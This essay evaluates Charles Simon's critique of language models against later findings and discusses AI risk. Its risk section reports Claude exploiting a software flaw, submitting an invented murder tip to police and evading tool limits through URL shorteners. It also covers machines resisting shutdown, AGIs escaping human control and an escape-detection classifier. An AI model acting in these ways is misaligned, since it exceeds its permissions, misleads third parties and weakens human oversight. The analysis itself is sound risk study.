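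Other projects gathered facts faster. ConceptNet grew out of an MIT project launched in 1999 to collect everyday knowledge from the public. Version 4 supplied around 560,000 relations among 320,000 concepts to the system in *Evolution of Ideas* (2012). NELL, a program that read the web, had acquired 120 million beliefs by 2018, each with a confidence weight like those on links in the UKS. The DARPA paper still called machine common sense an unsolved problem. Taking facts from an LLM would fill a graph even faster, but a shortage of facts was evidently not these projects' only problem.

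Simon's best reply is that his graph is supposed to learn from experience, which Cyc did not do. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) makes a similar recommendation. It says that the work on Cyc will not be wasted, but that the basis of common sense in experience needs much more attention. The DARPA paper adds that people do much of their common-sense reasoning by mentally simulating what they have seen and done. All of this favors Simon's 2023 recommendation to build a robot's senses before its language. The 2025 plans partly reverse that order, since they bring in an LLM while the vision work is still limited to handwritten digits.

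Mental simulation may also need more than links. The UKS could store the rule that a tower of blocks falls if stacked too high, but predicting whether a particular tower will fall requires calculations based on how far each block overhangs the one below and where the weight lies. A programmer could write an agent to do these calculations, but then the knowledge of how towers fall would be in the agent's code and not in the graph.

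Simon claims that the UKS can store any concept the human mind can create. If it can, so can a long enough piece of text, and he does not think that text understands anything. There is very little evidence about what the software can do with the concepts it stores, which is what matters. The society's descriptions of both programs include no test scores or comparisons with other systems, and no measured results for the UKS appear to have been published. Nobody can yet judge the UKS by what it fails to do, which is how Simon judges language models. The page for Brain Simulator Thought lists the initial upload as still in progress and testing and documentation as open items, and it offers no releases.

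### A faster way to multiply matrices

Language models now do some of the work that Simon intended for his own design. In AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II*, he predicted that one of the first applications of AGI would be speech recognition that could "intuit words from the context of other words" and ask about anything it misheard. Language models learn to infer words from context in this way.

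Simon's claim that nobody should expect GPT to define a new algorithm has held up worst. The clearest test involves multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called ω. By 2024, decades of work had lowered the best upper limit on ω to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

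In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, by one of its models, that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. These figures ignore constant factors, and the result won't speed up practical computing. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how several mathematicians then confirmed the result using their own methods. Rafael Pass gave an independent constructive proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

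On November 24 OpenAI released a second paper, of 111 pages, proving that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof is by contradiction. The model showed that a faster method could repeatedly compress certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, but it also proved that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

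Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the October result came from an unnamed internal model. The reports on this system do not describe its design, but a system that can write a 111-page mathematical paper presumably is a language model or contains one. The role of language models is clearer in a smaller result from the year before. Rybin (2025), in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, asked how quickly one can multiply a series of matrices, found no literature even on three, and had an answer in a few days. Rybin credits the help of two LLMs, o3 and GPT-5.

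Simon expected GPT to find and adapt algorithms already in its training data, but no published algorithm came close to 9/4. Only the wording of his claim could be defended, by taking "define" to mean writing an algorithm out in full. Pass's proof was constructive, and the title of Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, mentions an explicit algorithm. This suggests that OpenAI's model may have proved that faster algorithms exist without writing one out in full. The proofs also count against Simon's remark that GPT-4 is poor at working backwards from a desired result to the steps that reach it, at least as a limit on later models, because finding a proof often requires working this way.

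They are weaker evidence of understanding in Simon's sense, because matrices, unlike blocks, have no weight or texture. On the way to its main result in the November paper, the model also proved a new lower bound on the difficulty of checking that all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a problem open since the 1970s, and that two outside mathematicians had to point it out. The model's failure to announce the discovery seems to be weak evidence that it didn't understand its own proof, since nobody at OpenAI noticed the discovery either, and people there presumably have the understanding that Simon says models lack.

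### Testing for internal models

Simon has not softened his view of language models. In the video, which was online by November 2025, he says that ChatGPT "understands nothing" and tries to make up for it "by storing trillions of cases". He defines understanding something as connecting it to other nodes in one's graph and using the result to make predictions. This definition is more useful than his earlier statements because researchers can look inside a network for connected knowledge and test its predictions on cases that were not in its training data.

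Kenneth Li and colleagues had done both in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. When the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of training, it still made almost no illegal moves in those games, so it was not looking up stored cases.

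Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. To test whether the first network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other color. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, which a much simpler probe could read.

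So a network trained only on sequences of symbols can build a model of what produced them. Othello is an easy case, with 64 squares and fixed rules. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained similar networks on directions for taxi rides in New York City. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that could not exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy to 67%. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says that the world models of current LLMs "are lacking" but that measuring them will help researchers improve them. His view supports a weaker version of Simon's charge, since it treats having a world model as a matter of degree.

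Vafa also worked with Marina Mancoridis and two others on a 2025 study of what they call potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that a short exam can measure a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which good questions will catch. A model might misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, in which case passing the exam proves little about its understanding.

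The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They were then asked to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognized that it didn't.

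This is much better evidence for an "illusion of understanding" than Simon's own, and provides the kind of test he never specified. But a system that understood nothing should have scored close to 1, and these models did much better. All seven were also released by early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Language models in robots

Simon's definition of understanding refers to the physical world, so robots ought to be the hardest test. In July 2023, three months after his TechTalks article, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2. It built RT-2 by taking models trained on text and images from the web and training them further on recordings of a robot arm at work. The arm's movements were written as strings of numbers so that the models could produce them like words. Across more than 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with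 32% for its predecessor. When asked to pick up something that could serve as a hammer, it chose a rock. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, which also builds on a model trained on text and images. It controlled a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it.

Both groups started with language and images and added the body last, the order Simon had advised against. Tidying an unfamiliar bedroom takes much less than a three-year-old knows about objects, but it is far beyond anything the UKS has demonstrated. RT-2 also gives Simon some support. Its developers found that training on web data helped the arm choose the right object but taught it no new movements, which had to come from recordings of a robot acting in the world.

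Some prominent researchers still share Simon's doubts. Brown University (2026) reports that Yann LeCun sees the LLM approach as "essentially a dead end". Like Simon, LeCun wants systems that plan using an internal model of the world. But LeCun would train them on images, video, audio and other noisy data, whereas people have typed in most of the facts in Simon's graph so far.

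## What the critique implies for AI risk

In his writing on risk, Simon warns about AGI, and mostly about what people will do with it. He does not conclude from his view that LLMs lack understanding that they can do little harm, or that serious danger is a long way off.

### What Simon has said about danger

Kirkus Reviews called the 2018 book an "optimistic assessment". Simon restated its case in *Will computers revolt?* (2019), a journal article adapted from one of the book's chapters. He argued that people fight over food, mates, land and status, and that machines will want none of these. He predicted that computers would gain control of more and more of society because people follow their advice, and would eventually build a civilization of their own.

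Simon expects that this future will probably have far fewer humans, that the machines will care for them roughly as people care for pets, and that the few who can't be constructive "will be removed". If people have not dealt with overpopulation or energy shortages by then, the machines may impose solutions that look like genocide or acts of war. He published a shorter version of the argument in Digital Trends, *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?*, where he added that all his scenarios assume appropriate safeguards.

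The weakest part of Simon's case is his claim that a computer would try to preserve itself only if someone programmed it to. On the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, he proposed giving AGIs the goal of collecting, building and spreading knowledge. A switched-off machine can't collect knowledge, so this goal alone gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. Simon answers that developers will discard any system that resists replacement, because it would be a nuisance. That works only if they notice the resistance in time to stop it. He also warns that an AGI spread across many servers could be hard to shut down without a built-in off switch, and says "we can only hope" that developers will make one a priority.

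In May 2020 Simon told AI Time Journal that AGI carried some risk, "particularly the risk of abuse by human developers". If people build machines of conquest, he said, those machines might one day choose to conquer them. That August he told the journal that he wasn't worried about robots like those in the *Terminator* films. He expected a malicious AGI to interfere in elections to put obedient leaders in power, which is cheaper and less messy than war. He said that whether AGI threatened human existence would depend on how people handled the next few decades, especially with regard to the environment.

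In a 2022 opinion piece for HSToday, Simon asked what would happen if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran owned the first powerful AGI, and argued that the West had to build it first. A second article, *Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and national security*, published in TechTalks that December, added terrorist groups to the list. In both, he thought AGI was more likely to be used to manipulate public opinion and financial markets than for armed conquest. He also mentioned spying and blackmail in the second.

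By February 2023, when Simon wrote about ChatGPT for INFORMS, his subject was how AGI would arrive. He predicted that it would come gradually, without a sudden "singularity". He also repeated OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but incorrect answers, and two months later he remarked on unreliable answers to health questions. These two comments are about as close as he came to a warning about LLMs themselves.

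### Harm without understanding

Other writers do judge how dangerous LLMs are by how they work. An article in China Daily (2026) argues that a chatbot's responses are "predictable and not inherently dangerous" because it only produces the words most likely to follow a prompt. Simon's criticism could easily lead a reader to the same view. But the words an LLM produces can be commands, and developers now routinely connect LLMs to software that carries them out.

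Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its LLM, Claude, did with such connections. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

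Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

Claude needed a form and an internet connection to send the police an invented tip, but it did not need to know that objects have weight or that towers fall over. If Simon is right that an LLM does not know what the word "murder" stands for, that is not reassuring, because someone who did know would be less likely to send such a tip as an exercise. Most of the other behavior Anthropic reported was what it calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when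 it should stop. Persistence requires skill at finding another route, and not understanding why the restriction exists would make it worse.

Simon said in Adventures in Machine Learning's *AGI Neuron Simulators and More with Charles Simon* that an AGI is dangerous in the wrong hands while it is smart enough to carry out harmful plans but "not smart enough to figure out that they're a bad idea". He was talking about the first AGIs, but the description fits a highly capable LLM at least as well if, as he thinks, LLMs understand nothing.

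People are already misusing such systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused Claude models. Many commentators worry about AI finding software flaws on a large scale, but Anthropic considers it a greater risk that attackers can work faster at every stage of an attack, against more targets and with fewer resources. Simon had predicted in HSToday that AGIs would make hackers more efficient, but hackers have already become more efficient using AI that falls short of AGI.

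None of this shows that an LLM could threaten humanity's existence. A system with a poor grasp of cause and effect might well fail at a long campaign in the physical world, where it would have to cope with supply problems, broken equipment and people who fight back. This is the best argument for taking some comfort in Simon's critique. But in his own scenario, a malicious AGI sways voters and moves markets without a physical campaign. A system can do much of that with text, where LLMs are strongest.

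### How much time there is

Simon argues that bigger LLMs will never become AGI, but he still expects AGI too soon for there to be plenty of time to prepare. In his 2018 book, he predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, and that in 30 years there would be machines a million times as smart. In August 2020 he expected AGI within a decade, though he thought it might take another 10 or 20 years for most people to agree that it existed. He wrote again in HSToday that AGI was likely within a decade.

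These forecasts don't depend on progress in LLMs, because Simon thinks adequate hardware already exists and the only thing missing is an insight into how intelligence works. On the podcast, he estimated the hardware needed by treating the brain as a graph. The neocortex has 16 billion neurons, and he guessed that each node takes about 100 of them, mainly so that the node survives when some neurons die. That gives at most 160 million nodes, which a large desktop computer with a terabyte of memory could hold, or a rack of servers if he was off by a factor of ten. From this and his estimate that the program itself might be only 7.5 MB, he concluded that "somebody might have the insight at any time", with a real AGI to follow in a small number of years.

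If he is right, the danger could come from projects that few regulators are watching. Some rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A small team that wrote a compact program and ran it on a few servers would stay far below that threshold. Without a large data center, it might also attract no attention until it had a product to sell.

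There are good reasons to doubt this scenario. Even a 7.5 MB program would have to learn nearly everything it knew, which could take enough computing power for regulators to notice. The figure of 100 neurons per node is also a guess. But these are reasons to doubt Simon, and anyone who uses his critique of LLMs to argue that there is plenty of time has to reject the rest of what he says.

LLMs could also help bring about AGI sooner without ever becoming AGI themselves. Simon believes that AGI requires an algorithm no one has discovered yet. If he is right, a model that can find a better way to multiply matrices than anyone had found in decades might help researchers discover it. His complaint that ChatGPT delays AGI is less plausible when applied to models that do research.

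### Gradual arrival

Simon's prediction that AGI will arrive gradually sounds more reassuring. In the 2019 article, he argued that self-awareness would emerge slowly enough for both computers and people to adapt. The first thinking machines would be few, and human minders would watch them closely. Accidents would happen and get a lot of publicity, and society would hold the people in charge responsible, as it does with drivers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reaches a similarly calm conclusion from a different premise, that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of. It argues that they can do so without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

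Anthropic's response to its incidents gives this view some support. The company found the behavior while the damage was still small, and said it was changing Claude's training to make it less likely. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A sudden leap to superhuman AI would not allow such repairs. But a company can correct a mistake only after somebody notices it, and the Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it.

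Simon gives strong reasons to think that people won't notice the most important mistakes, although he doesn't present these reasons as an objection. He told AI Time Journal in August 2020 that at every step "AGI progress will seem like a good idea". Each advance will make a voice assistant or a car work better, and companies will sell it on its own merits. On the podcast he said that nobody will really be able to notice when machines reach human-level intelligence. He also expects people to argue for years about whether it has happened, which would delay any government that planned to act when AGI arrived.

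Control could pass to machines in the same way. In both the 2019 article and TechTalks, Simon asks what president would unplug an adviser whose strategies had worked. No single decision to follow good advice looks like giving up control, but together these decisions leave people unable to manage without the adviser. He compares the change to *Homo sapiens* replacing *Homo erectus*, which happened too slowly for any individual to have been aware of it. If the machines are patient, he writes, the human population "will not even notice". He presents this as a peaceful outcome, but it would leave people with no way to correct mistakes, because they wouldn't notice them.

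Simon expects progress to be gradual until AGIs exist, and then rapid as they improve. He counts the rapid improvement as good news because it leaves people little time to misuse the machines. According to the TechTalks article, AGIs will soon act "in their own best interests rather than doing the bidding of humans", and will eliminate any rogue machines among them. Many AI safety researchers regard this loss of human control as the main danger. Simon is relying on the machines' interests to remain compatible with people's after people can no longer change them. People would therefore have to make most corrections before AGI arrives, when, by his account, few will agree that it is near.

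### Building it first

Simon's main practical advice is that the West should build AGI before its rivals do. Borrowing from nuclear deterrence and the National Rifle Association, he wrote in HSToday that "the best way to stop a bad AGI is with a good AGI". If AGI is inevitable, this argument has some merit, because a careful developer who holds back only leaves careless ones to build it. In 2020 he gave a similar reason for his own work, saying that taking part let him help keep AGI benign.

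The usual objection is that a race makes careful developers less careful. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which each team can go faster by cutting back on safety, and the safety of the winner's AI depends on the precautions that team kept. They found that adding teams, or increasing the hostility between them, could make a disaster more likely. A team that hates the idea of a rival winning will accept more risk to finish first. Simon encourages this hostility by describing the contest as one between the West and its enemies. A government that believes it must be first will also find it harder to wait for the results of safety tests.

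*How to create a good AGI* accepts that stopping a malicious AI will probably require a good one, but warns that the people building defenses could end up in a constant arms race with those building new threats. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can usually tell who attacked it and can threaten to strike back. But the attacks Simon expects, such as swaying an election or manipulating a market, are much easier to hide.

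His other claims make a lasting lead look even less likely. A 7.5 MB program is small enough to email, so a rival could steal it in seconds. And if AGIs stop taking orders after the first few generations, as he predicts, the country that builds them first would control them only briefly. During that time its safeguards would matter more than its lead, because the machines would start out on their own with whatever goals it had given them.
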